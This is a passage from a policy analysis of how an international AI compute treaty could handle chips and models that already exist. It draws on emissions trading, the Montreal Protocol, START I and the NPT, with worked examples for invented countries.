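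Some changes make a chip more useful without changing its serial number. High-bandwidth memory is bonded into the chip's package, so owners can't easily add more, though a specialist factory might be able to. Faster networking is much easier to install. Neither change would raise a chip's H100e, so a modification rule based only on H100e would cover neither. The treaty would need separate limits on memory and on the speed of connections between exempt chips.

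A firmware update could make a chip faster by letting it draw more power, with no physical change for an inspector to find. But owners also need updates to fix security flaws, and inspectors may want them to install new monitoring software. If every update ended the exemption, owners would avoid the useful ones, much as Detroit Edison had reason to avoid better turbine blades. Inspectors could publish a list of approved versions that owners can install without losing the exemption.

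Unlike power plants, chips can be moved. Moving a thousand exempt chips from scattered offices into one data centre leaves each chip unchanged but makes it much easier to train a large model on them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already require approval for moves, and chips could stay exempt after an approved move. Sales abroad need a stricter rule, because if chips stayed exempt after a sale, a country that had reached its cap could keep adding chips by buying other countries' old ones.

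The 2007 Duke ruling suggests one more choice. A repaired chip that goes from working half the time to working all the time does twice as much computing in a year, but its capacity is the same. The repair would be a modification under a limit on how much computing a country does, but not under a stock limit, which counts capacity.

### AI models trained before the agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a similar exemption for AI models. Their ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations would not stop people from using existing models that had exceeded that limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

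Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations. For DeepSeek-R1, that is about 2.5% of the computing that went into the original. Because this limit on modification is a number, nobody has to decide whether a particular change is routine. It would still be hard to police, since 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks. Successive rounds of training would also have to count together. Otherwise, an owner could make a large change in several smaller steps, as the EPA's 20% rule would have allowed.

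A model doesn't wear out, and its owner can copy it to new chips, so this exemption would never end through retirement. But the exemption might become less valuable if better training methods let developers make equally capable models within the limit.

### Would owners run old chips longer?

Stavins thinks exemptions do the most harm when equipment is slow to wear out and become obsolete, as power plants are. Chips last only a few years, which makes cars a closer comparison. Stavins describes a study of the 1981 American emission standards for new cars. The standards raised prices, so people kept their old cars longer. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards. After six years they were lower, because enough old cars had left the road.

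An exemption for existing chips could matter for longer, and do more damage, than that comparison suggests. Chips become obsolete quickly because manufacturers keep selling large numbers of better ones, and a cap would slow that down. Suppose an old H100 earns $3,000 a year before electricity, and its electricity costs $700. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the chip will earn less than its electricity costs after about four years. If a cap on new chips slows the fall to 10% a year, that takes almost 14 years, and the chip will probably break first.

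Without a cap, many owners would replace an old chip sooner, since a newer one does more work with the same electricity and floor space. Once a country has used up its allowance for new chips, owners there can only keep the old chip or go without.

Even a modest extension of the exempt chips' lifetimes would matter. Country A starts with 10 million H100e of exempt chips, most of them nearly new at the cutoff. If every chip lasts four years, none will be running four years after the cutoff. If owners stretch that to six years, about 8.4 million H100e will still be running then. With a common cap of 6 million H100e for new chips, A could hold 14.4 million H100e instead of 6 million.

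Old chips are worse for a treaty than new ones because they lack newer security features and are harder to monitor. Keeping them longer also keeps the total above the cap. But unlike old coal plants, which emit more pollution than new plants for each unit of electricity, old chips do no more computing per H100e than new ones.

In 1977 Congress exempted existing power plants for as long as they operated, which helped keep them running longer. A chip treaty could avoid this by setting a date when all exemptions end, even for chips that still work.

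## Allocating rights by past use: emissions trading

In 1990 Congress put old coal plants under a national limit on sulfur dioxide but kept them exempt from the standards for new plants. It gave their owners free permits, called allowances, based mostly on how much fuel each plant had burned. An owner who cut pollution could sell the spare allowances. A chip treaty could similarly give Country A allowances for the 10 million H100e it already holds and let it sell some to Country B or C.

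### What one Tennessee boiler received

The 1990 scheme, the Acid Rain Program, began with the dirtiest large plants in 1995 and covered nearly all fossil-fuel power plants from 2000. Each allowance lets its holder emit one ton of sulfur dioxide in a stated year or later. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines a plant's baseline as its average annual fuel use from 1985 to 1987, measured in millions of British thermal units (mmBtu). Regulators could leave out shutdowns of four months or more and adjust for accidents. Those years had ended before the law passed, and most utilities had already reported their fuel use to the Department of Energy, so nobody could burn more coal to get a bigger allocation.

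For large, dirty plants, the formula from 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements*, is:

allowances per year = baseline × 1.2 ÷ 2,000

The 1.2 is a standard emission rate in pounds per mmBtu, the same rate the EPA set for new coal boilers in 1971. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons.

eCFR's *Initial allocations for phase I and phase II* lists 84,419 allowances a year in 1995–1999 for the first boiler at the Cumberland plant in Tennessee, plus 2,281 that the government held back to sell, for a total of 86,700. The formula for those years used a rate of 2.5 pounds, so the boiler's baseline must have been about 69.4 million mmBtu. At 1.2 pounds, that baseline gives 41,616 allowances a year.

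The boiler got only some of these. According to the EPA's *Technical Documentation for the 1998 Reallocation of Allowances* (1998), the formulas for all plants added up to 9.867 million tons a year from 2010, but the law capped the total at 8.9 million. The EPA therefore cut every plant's share by about 10%, which reduced Cumberland's to about 37,500. It also held back 2.8% for auctions and sales, which left about 36,500, not counting a small bonus for plants in Tennessee and nine other states.

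If the boiler burned as much fuel as before and emitted 4 pounds per mmBtu, it would need about 139,000 allowances. With a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide, it would need about 14,000, and its owner could sell the other 22,600. The law does not end a plant's allocation when it shuts down, so the owner would still receive 36,500 allowances every year if the boiler closed, and the allowances gave owners no reason to keep old plants open.

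The formula had many exceptions. One clause divided 7,000 extra allowances among the units of any utility that supplied electricity, steam and natural gas in one city and one neighbouring county. Another listed 11 units by name. Plants that already emitted less than 1.2 pounds usually got allowances based on their own lower rate plus 20%, so a clean plant could receive fewer allowances than a dirty one that burned the same amount of fuel.

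Most of these favours counted toward the cap, so they took allowances from other plants and did not add to pollution. The exceptions, which came on top of the cap, were up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year until 2009 and a permanent 50,000 a year. A chip treaty could use the same rule, cutting everyone's share in proportion if the special cases add up to more than the agreed total.

### Surplus allowances and windfall profits in Europe

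The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covered about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from power plants and factories. For the first phase, 2005 to 2007, each government drew up its own plan, subject to the European Commission's approval, and the EU-wide cap was the sum of these plans. Most governments lacked good records for individual plants and had to ask companies for their past emissions. The companies knew that a higher figure could bring them more allowances.

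*Over-allocation or abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) estimates from plant-level data that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of allowances issued. An earlier version, which covered only 2005, put the gap at about 4%. The price of allowances reached about €30 a tonne in April 2006, then roughly halved within days when the first emissions figures came out. It was close to zero by the end of 2007 because companies could not save these allowances for the next phase.

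Companies may have cut emissions while the price was high, so a surplus does not prove that governments issued too many allowances. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) estimated what each country would have emitted without the scheme. It found both over-allocation and real cuts, but in some cases emissions were higher than its model predicted.

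Power companies profited while the allowance price was high. A coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses up €18 of allowances for each megawatt-hour when the price is €20 a tonne. Its owner got the allowances free but could sell them, so the plant won't generate unless the price of electricity covers their value. The economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch generators passed on 60 to 100% of this cost. Consultants to the British government estimated that British generators gained about £800 million a year.

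Electricity would have become more expensive even if governments had sold the allowances, but the money would have gone to the public rather than to power companies. Similarly, a cloud company with free chip allowances could charge customers more because computing was scarce, and keep the extra revenue.

A surplus of 3% would matter much less for chips. European emissions were fairly flat, so a small surplus could last for years. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would use up a 3% surplus in about 12 days.

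### RECLAIM's generous start

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) in Los Angeles gives a better idea of what might happen with chips. It set a declining limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from more than 350 factories and power plants. EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002) explains that the local regulator based allocations on each site's past activity and the pollution rules that already applied to it. Many companies could use their busiest recent year as their baseline, and California was in recession when the scheme began. In 1994 the regulator issued permits for about 40,000 tons, but the companies emitted about 25,000.

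The limit fell every year and reached the level of actual emissions around 2000. The regulator, South Coast AQMD, had warned of this, but according to the EPA most companies did not act in advance. Then California ran short of electricity, and its gas-fired power plants operated much more than usual. The price of a permit rose from about $4,000 a ton in 1999 to roughly $40,000 in 2000. In January 2001 the regulator proposed changes to lower prices (South Coast AQMD, 2001), and that year it removed the large power plants from the general market.

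The EPA based its explanation largely on interviews with just over 20 people. It said their views might not be representative, and the regulator disagreed with many of them. But the 1994 surplus alone would have given companies little reason to buy pollution controls early.

If chip holdings grew 2.5-fold a year, a cap 60% above current holdings, about the same margin as RECLAIM had in 1994, would start to limit them after about six months. Companies that had ordered chips or started data centres during those months would then have to compete for allowances. A generous first cap might make a treaty easier to sign, but it could cause a spike in allowance prices soon afterwards.

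### Newcomers and closures

A scheme that allocates rights by past use gives nothing to newcomers. The Acid Rain Program made a partial exception for plants already under construction. Plants that were begun before the end of 1990 and opened between 1993 and 1995 received allowances at a rate of at most 0.3 pounds per mmBtu, a quarter of the rate for old, high-emitting plants. Plants that opened later received none and had to buy them.

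Congress made sure that some allowances would be for sale by having the EPA hold back 250,000 each year. Anyone could buy them, and the proceeds went to the owners who had given them up. If a treaty held back the same share, 2.8%, of the 11.05 million H100e that A, B and C own together, about 310,000 H100e would be for sale. That is six times Country C's stock, but A could outbid C for all of it unless the treaty limited who could buy.

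European governments mostly gave newcomers free allowances from reserves set aside for new plants. This could reward the wrong investments. Under Germany's early rules, a new coal plant could receive about twice as many allowances per unit of electricity as a new gas plant. A similar reserve for chips could go to companies that weren't really new. If it were open to any new data centre, A's largest company could set up a subsidiary and apply.

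Most European governments also cancelled a plant's allowances when it closed, which gave owners a reason to keep unprofitable plants open. Suppose a factory receives 100,000 free allowances a year, worth €2 million at €20 each, and loses €1 million a year before counting them. Its owner would do better to keep it open at low output and sell the spare allowances than to close it.

### Auctions and benchmarks

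From 2013 the EU made most power companies buy their allowances at auction, though some lower-income member states could still give them some for free. Factories that might lose business to competitors abroad kept more of their free allowances. The EU now calculated these by multiplying a factory's past output by a benchmark, rather than simply using its past emissions. The benchmark was based on the emissions per unit of output of the most efficient tenth of European plants making the same product. A cement works with high emissions therefore got no more free allowances per tonne of clinker than one with low emissions.

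EU law for 2021 to 2030 still leaves about 43% of emissions allowances to be given out free, mostly to industry, and reserves 57% for auction. Under a schedule adopted in 2023, free allowances for goods such as steel, cement and aluminium begin to shrink in 2026 and end in 2034, as a charge on the carbon in imports replaces them.

Benchmarks would be hard to design for chips. One tonne of clinker is much like another, but a small AI model may use a tiny fraction of the computing that a large model needs to produce a thousand words, and nobody can say in advance how much computing a research project should need.

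Auctions are simpler to design, but the parties would have to agree on who gets the money, because a treaty has no treasury to collect it as a national government does. A, the largest buyer, would want to know how much of its payment would go to B.

### When the starting allocation doesn't matter

Under certain conditions, the way a government first distributes allowances doesn't affect who ends up using them, because trading moves them to whoever values them most. Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, call this the independence property and trace it to work by Montgomery and Coase. When it holds, a government can hand out allowances to win political support without making the cap less effective or more expensive to meet.

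Suppose a country starts with *E* allowances, can buy or sell them at a price *P*, and gets a benefit *V*(*x*) from holding *x* chips. It chooses *x* to make *V*(*x*) − *P*(*x* − *E*) as large as possible, so it should keep adding chips until one more is worth exactly *P*. The starting allocation *E* changes how much money the country ends up with, but not the best choice of *x*.

Suppose a treaty caps the three invented countries at the 11.05 million H100e they already hold, and each allowance permits one H100e for one year. In A, the first chip is worth $16,000 a year, and each further million H100e lowers the value of the next chip by $1,000. The first chip is worth $12,000 a year in B and $10,100 in C, and in both countries each further million lowers the value of the next chip by $2,000. At these invented values, the market price of an allowance is $8,000. The table gives holdings in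 millions of H100e.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, by past holdings | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Start, equal shares | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| After trading, from either start | 8 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Yearly payment, by past holdings | receives $16bn | pays $8bn | pays $8bn |
| Yearly payment, equal shares | pays $34.5bn | receives $13.5bn | receives $21.1bn |

A ends up with 8 million H100e either way, but the choice of allocation is worth about $50 billion a year to it. Auctioning all the allowances and dividing the revenue equally would leave each country with the same chips and money as equal shares would.

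This result assumes that trading costs nothing and that every party takes the price as given. If inspecting and approving each transfer cost $1,000 per allowance, A would sell 1.5 million instead of 2 million. The result also assumes that a country's wealth doesn't affect how much computing it wants. C might spend part of its $21 billion on more chips, or be unable to raise $8 billion if it has to buy allowances.

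### Why A might refuse to sell

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, a 1984 paper by the economist Robert Hahn, analyzes a permit market in which one participant is large enough to influence the price. If that participant starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price up. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down. Its market power makes no difference only if it starts with exactly the number it would use in a competitive market.

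In the example, suppose A knows that its sales affect the price, while B and C accept whatever price results. If A keeps *x* million allowances, B and C will pay $1,000 × *x* for the last one they buy. If A starts with *E* million, it does best to keep (16 + *E*)/3 million. Starting with 10 million, it keeps about 8.7 million and sells only 1.3 million, at $8,667 each. Starting with an equal share, it buys less than it would in a competitive market and ends up with about 6.6 million. Each extra million that A starts with now leaves it with a third of a million more at the end. B and C are governments too and might bargain harder, but the outcome would still depend on the starting allocation.

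Rivalry could stop trade altogether. Power companies generally don't care who buys their spare sulfur dioxide allowances, but A's government might think that each H100e B has weakens A's position. Before any trade, B would pay $10,000 a year for one more allowance, while A's last chip is worth $6,000 a year to A. If A's government thinks that one more chip in B costs A more than $4,000 a year in security or lost business, it won't sell B any allowances, and B will be limited to its starting allocation.

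When the United States restricted the H20, it accepted billions of dollars in lost Nvidia sales for this kind of reason. It later relaxed its controls, so governments can change their minds. But a country that plans to rely on buying allowances from a rival is taking a big risk.

Large AI companies might hold on to allowances too, because some compete with their own customers in selling AI services. A company that sold an allowance to a start-up for $8,000 might lose more than that if the start-up took some of its business. An annual auction would guarantee some supply, and a limit on how many allowances one company could buy would make it harder for the largest companies to buy them all.

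### When future rights depend on present use

If the treaty recalculates allocations from recent use, which economists call updating, holders have another reason not to sell. Suppose next year's allowances go to whoever uses chips this year. If A sells B an allowance and B uses it, B earns the right to another, so A loses next year's allowance as well as this year's. At $8,000 a year and 10% interest, an allowance that renews every year forever is worth about $88,000. A would want the full amount, and C might not be able to borrow that much.

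Updating also encourages waste. An owner with no useful work for an old chip could spend perhaps $700 a year on electricity running pointless calculations on it to keep a right worth $8,000 a year. If allocations depended on chips installed instead of chips used, the owner could leave the chip idle in a rack and keep the right without paying for the electricity.

European cement companies did something similar under the rules that began in 2013. A plant whose output fell below half its historical level lost half its free allowances, and more if output fell further. Frédéric Branger and colleagues found in 2015 that companies with several underused plants had spread production among them to keep each above the threshold. Expectations about future allocations might also explain some of the unexpectedly high emissions that Anderson and colleagues found in the first phase.

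The Acid Rain Program avoided this by never updating its baseline. A utility could close a plant and sell its allowances without receiving fewer in later years. But four decades later, the allocations still reflect how much coal each plant burned in the mid-1980s. A baseline for chips would become outdated much sooner, since most of the hardware in it would be gone within about six years. A treaty could avoid both problems by listing in advance how many allowances each country will get each year, and not changing the list in response to what the country does with its chips.

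## Phasing old stock down or counting it at a discount

The Montreal Protocol has a schedule that sets how much of each ozone-depleting chemical a country may produce and consume each year, as a percentage of that country's baseline. A chip treaty could use a similar schedule to lower Country A's limit over time, starting from the 10 million H100e it already holds. The treaty could also count old chips at a discount, or forbid A to replace them and let its stock shrink as they break.

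### From 1986 levels to zero

The Protocol began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, developed countries had to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut both to 25% of those levels from 1994, and end both from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential. Developed countries could keep making some CFCs for developing countries until 2010, on a separate schedule with 1995–97 as its base years.

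The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 schedule stopped at a 50% cut in CFCs. Governments tightened it as substitutes appeared, and Du Pont, a major producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Computing power has no comparable substitute, so negotiators of a chip treaty could not count on its schedule becoming easier to meet.

*Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tests whether producers raised their output before the treaty to get a higher baseline. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6% a year until 1987. The paper models how production in the United States and production elsewhere, mainly in Europe and Japan, responded to each other, controlling for GDP and oil prices. It attributes about 200,000 tonnes of extra production,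 roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made, to strategic behaviour before the treaty.

Their results give this only weak support. From 1958 to 1974, each extra tonne of American output led to 1.06 extra tonnes elsewhere. The figure rose to 1.69 in 1975–82, when nobody was planning a treaty, and then only to 1.78 in 1983–87. The 200,000 tonnes come from comparing the last period with the first, so they include a rise that mostly happened before the negotiations. Auffhammer and colleagues link that earlier rise to an American ban on most CFC spray cans, after which foreign producers took over part of the market.

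### Base years that were still to come

In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as well. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they don't damage the ozone layer. Companies had adopted them to replace CFCs and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), another group of ozone-depleting refrigerants. The table gives the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*, with each cut as a percentage of the baseline.

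| | Developed countries | China and most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC base years | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Added to the HFC average | 15% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline |
| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Later cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
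| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet states have slightly easier terms than other developed countries. Adding HCFCs to the baseline gives countries room to switch from HCFCs to HFCs, and developing countries had more switching left to do.

The base years for developed countries were over before anyone signed, so no company could raise its country's baseline by producing more. Chinese companies knew more than three years ahead that 2020 to 2022 would count toward their country's baseline, and they expected the government to divide the national quota according to sales. The financial newspaper Securities Times reported in early 2023 that the companies had sold HFCs almost regardless of cost to win a bigger share. Juhua, one of the largest, sold 46% more in 2020 while its prices fell by 32%, and its annual profit dropped from 899 million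 yuan to 95 million.

By the end of the period, R32, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000, a loss of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a tonne. If quotas followed average sales exactly, a company that sold one extra tonne at that loss in each of the three years would have paid a total of 12,000 to 18,000 yuan for the right to make one more tonne every year. Another producer, Yonghe, told the newspaper that it had stopped making R32 because its past sales were already roughly enough to get the quota it wanted.

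This is much better evidence than the CFC study, because the companies explained why they were selling at a loss. Weak demand during the pandemic could explain the low prices but not Juhua's higher sales.

It is harder to tell how much the rush raised China's national baseline. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2024) gives the baseline as 1.852 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for production and 0.904 billion for use. The 2019 figures were lower, at about 1.6 billion and 0.8 billion, but the HCFC addition could account for the difference.

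Whatever the cause, the limit is loose. China used 769 million tonnes in 2023, or 85% of its baseline, according to *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that wants faster cuts. On EIA's figures, China could use 6% more than it did in 2023 and still meet the first cut in 2029. China stopped companies from adding capacity for five common HFCs from January 2022, as Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported, but by then they had about twice the capacity they were using.

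The United States gave its companies no such opportunity, because EPA based their HFC allowances on their three best years between 2011 and 2019, before Congress ordered the phase-down in December 2020.

Later base years would help a latecomer in a chip treaty too. If Country C's base year came three years after Country A's and C's stock grew 2.5-fold a year until then, its baseline would rise from 50,000 H100e to about 780,000. If A had meanwhile cut its stock to 7 million, its lead would have shrunk from 200:1 to about 9:1. But C would have three years' notice that every chip would count toward its baseline, as the Chinese refrigerant makers did. If the treaty counted chips by location, A's companies could also raise C's baseline by moving chips there. Agreeing at the start on a maximum for late baselines would limit both problems.

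### Chemicals in storage and machines in use

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits the amount of these chemicals a country produces and consumes each year, not the stock it already holds. A chemical counts when a factory produces it, and recycled chemicals don't count as production (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

Stockpiles made the yearly limits harder to apply. Some countries that had exceeded a limit explained that they had stored the excess to destroy it or use it as raw material for other chemicals in a later year. The parties noted these explanations in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/17* and asked for a record of such cases. Countries could offer similar explanations under a chip treaty with yearly production limits, but under a stock limit a stored chip counts until inspectors certify that its owner has destroyed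 it.

Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners containing HCFC-22 can go on using them and do not have to convert them, according to EPA. But refrigerant for repairs is limited. Developed countries had to end nearly all HCFC consumption by 2020. Until 2030 they may use up to 0.5% of their baseline a year, mainly to service equipment that existed on 1 January 2020, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Developing countries have to stop by 2030 but may keep 2.5% for servicing if necessary, according to Hydrocarbons21.

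The Protocol phases down new supplies and lets old machines wear out. It shows that governments will accept cuts measured from a baseline, but it is weaker evidence that they would switch off working equipment to make those cuts.

### Counting an old chip as half

With discounted counting, inspectors would work out a country's total like this:

counted stock = Σ *nᵢ* × *cᵢ* × *dᵢ*

For each type of chip *i*, *n* is the number of chips, *c* is the capacity of each chip in H100e, and *d* is still the fraction of that capacity that counts toward the cap, but it can now differ between types. If a country has only legacy chips and *d* is 0.5 for all of them, a cap of 6 million H100e lets it hold 12 million H100e.

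START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar rule. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists site, each American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 bombers, although each bomber could carry as many as 20 missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the counting rules to the difficulty of verification. Supporters also argued that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to arrive.

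Age is a weak reason to discount a chip. An old chip's H100e already reflects its lower speed, so a discount for speed would count the lower speed twice. An old chip probably has fewer years left, but until it fails it does as much computing per H100e as a new one.

Energy cost is a slightly better reason. An A100 draws about 400 watts, or 1,250 watts per H100e, compared with 700 watts per H100e for an H100 and about 400 for a B200. A company might leave its A100s idle when electricity is expensive, but a government in a race would probably pay for the power.

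Weak networking is a stronger reason for a discount, because large training runs depend on fast connections, which H100e doesn't measure. But owners can install new cables, so this discount should last only as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are still isolated. The best reason for a discount is a verified restriction on what a chip can run, since it reduces the risk that the treaty is meant to control. However, such restrictions would be easiest to apply to recent chips with built-in security features, so this discount might go mostly to new chips.

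Discounts that vary with a chip's age can have odd effects. Suppose A's 10 million H100e are divided as in the table, which lists capacities in millions of H100e. Both the division and the discounts are invented.

| A's chips | Capacity | *d* | Counted stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| H100s | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| B200s | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | | 7.3 |

A could get down to a cap of 6 million by retiring either 1.3 million H100e of B200s or 2.6 million H100e of H100s. If it wanted to keep as much capacity as possible, it would retire its newest chips and keep the older ones, which are harder to monitor.

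Any discount also gives owners a reason to relabel chips. If restricted chips counted at a fifth and all others in full, A could meet the cap without retiring anything by getting half its stock classed as restricted, because that half would count as 1 million and the other half as 5 million. A treaty could discourage this by recording each chip's category with its serial number, ending the discount for any chip that inspectors could no longer check, and limiting how much capacity could qualify.

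### Letting chips wear out

The gentlest way to shrink a stock is attrition, in which the treaty bans replacements for old chips and owners run what they have until it fails. If a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, 73% (0.9³) of the original stock is left after three years.

The next table shows A's stock in millions of H100e. The discount column assumes that old chips count at half toward a common cap of 6 million, that a tenth of them retire each year, and that A fills the rest of the cap with new chips, which count in full. In the phase-down column, A's limit falls by a tenth of its baseline each year for five years. The attrition columns assume that A adds no new chips. The last of these also assumes, as before, that every chip lasts exactly four years and that A's stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

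| Years after the start | Discount | Phase-down | Attrition, a tenth a year | Attrition, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 7 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 6 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5 | 5.9 | 0 |

If a tenth of the chips retire each year anyway, A would have to switch off only about 300,000 H100e of working chips by the third year of the phase-down, and about 900,000 by the fifth. Negotiators who want a schedule that A would accept could therefore set the cuts close to the expected failure rate.

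They don't know that rate well, though. If chips last four years, attrition is slower than the phase-down for the first two years and then much faster. From the third year, A could buy replacements under the phase-down but not under attrition. Because it couldn't replace old chips, A would also have reason to keep them running longer, as owners of exempt coal plants did.

Attrition also treats owners unequally. If every chip lasts four years, a country that bought all its chips just before the cutoff keeps them for nearly four years, while one whose chips are three years old loses them all within a year. Under a phase-down, both would face the same percentage cuts.

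Under attrition, inspectors would have to check that no new chip has replaced an old one, which serial numbers would make fairly easy. A phase-down would require them to measure the whole stock accurately enough to detect a 10% cut, but they wouldn't need to check which chips A keeps.

### When the exemption ends

An exemption with no end date lasts as long as owners can keep the equipment running, as happened with coal plants. A single end date would force a large cut all at once. Suppose A's old chips are fully exempt for three years and a tenth retire each year. On the last day, A would have 7.3 million H100e of exempt chips and up to 6 million of new ones, and it would have to get rid of 7.3 million overnight. A's government would almost certainly ask for more time.

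A discount that shrinks each year avoids most of this. Suppose old chips count at half in the first year, the fraction rises by ten percentage points a year until they count in full after five years, and a tenth of the remaining chips retire each year. A's old stock would then count as 5 million at the start, followed by 5.4, 5.7, 5.8, 5.9 and 5.9 million, always below the cap of 6 million. A wouldn't have to switch off any working old chips, and after five years it would be under the same rule as everyone else. But it would have almost no lasting room for new chips during those years, and if its old chips lasted longer than expected, it would exceed the cap and start asking for a slower schedule.

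Exemptions can delay a phase-out in practice even when the treaty's deadline stays the same. Developed countries had agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide for fumigating soil, by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Eighteenth Meeting of the Parties* lists critical-use exemptions for 2007 and 2008 among the decisions of that 2006 meeting. The treaty had provided for these exemptions, but for the growers who received them, the effect was much the same as an extension.

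Growers at least needed the agreement of the other parties. If A could extend its own exemption, its companies would have little reason to prepare for the end date. Even a joint extension would penalise owners who had retired their chips on time, and they might wait longer to retire chips before the next deadline. The treaty could reduce that unfairness by making anyone who needs more time rent spare allowances from countries below the cap, so B and C would be paid for the delay.

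## Recognising existing holders: nuclear weapons and fissile material

The exemptions, discounts and allowances described so far mostly go to whoever owns old equipment, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 favours particular countries. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could join without giving up their weapons, and every other country that joined had to promise never to acquire any.

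### Five countries and a date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the definition. A country with an untested bomb would not have qualified. Because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, nobody had to declare an inventory to show which countries met the test.

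The treaty contains no explanation for the January 1967 cutoff. China, the last of the five, first tested in October 1964, and no other country tested until India did in May 1974, so any date in between would have produced the same list of nuclear-weapon states. The cutoff was probably useful because it had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no country could qualify by testing during the final negotiations. In November 1966, the UN General Assembly had appealed to all states to avoid actions that might hamper agreement, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists.

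Both superpowers wanted the treaty to recognise few nuclear-weapon states. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) explains that the United States feared that nuclear-armed allies might drag it into a catastrophic war, while the Soviet Union had realised after China's test that several nuclear states could soon share its borders. The cutoff date excluded the countries that seemed technically able to build a bomb within ten years, including Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and India.

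### What the other countries received

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or receive them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept these inspections. They promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them.

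In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V offered cheap access to nuclear explosives for civilian uses such as excavation, an idea that governments later dropped. Under Article VI, all parties must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and the treaty doesn't limit how many weapons the five may have in the meantime.

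The countries without nuclear weapons did have some leverage, because the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. They could have granted short extensions and asked for more disarmament each time. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the five nuclear-weapon states no longer needed the others' agreement to renew it. The parties also adopted measures to strengthen the treaty's five-yearly reviews, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

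### India's objection

Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* summarises India's argument that the 1967 date divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots and let the haves enlarge their arsenals without violating the treaty. India called this discriminatory and refused to join.

The cutoff date is harsher than a rule about behaviour, because a country can change its behaviour but not whether it tested a bomb before 1967. Under the current treaty, India could join only by giving up its weapons. For India to join as a nuclear-weapon state, the treaty would have to be amended, which requires the support of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. China, which fought a war with India in 1962, could therefore veto the amendment.

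Other states besides India had reservations about the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA lists India, Brazil, Argentina and France among the abstainers. American documents described in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty and that Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option.

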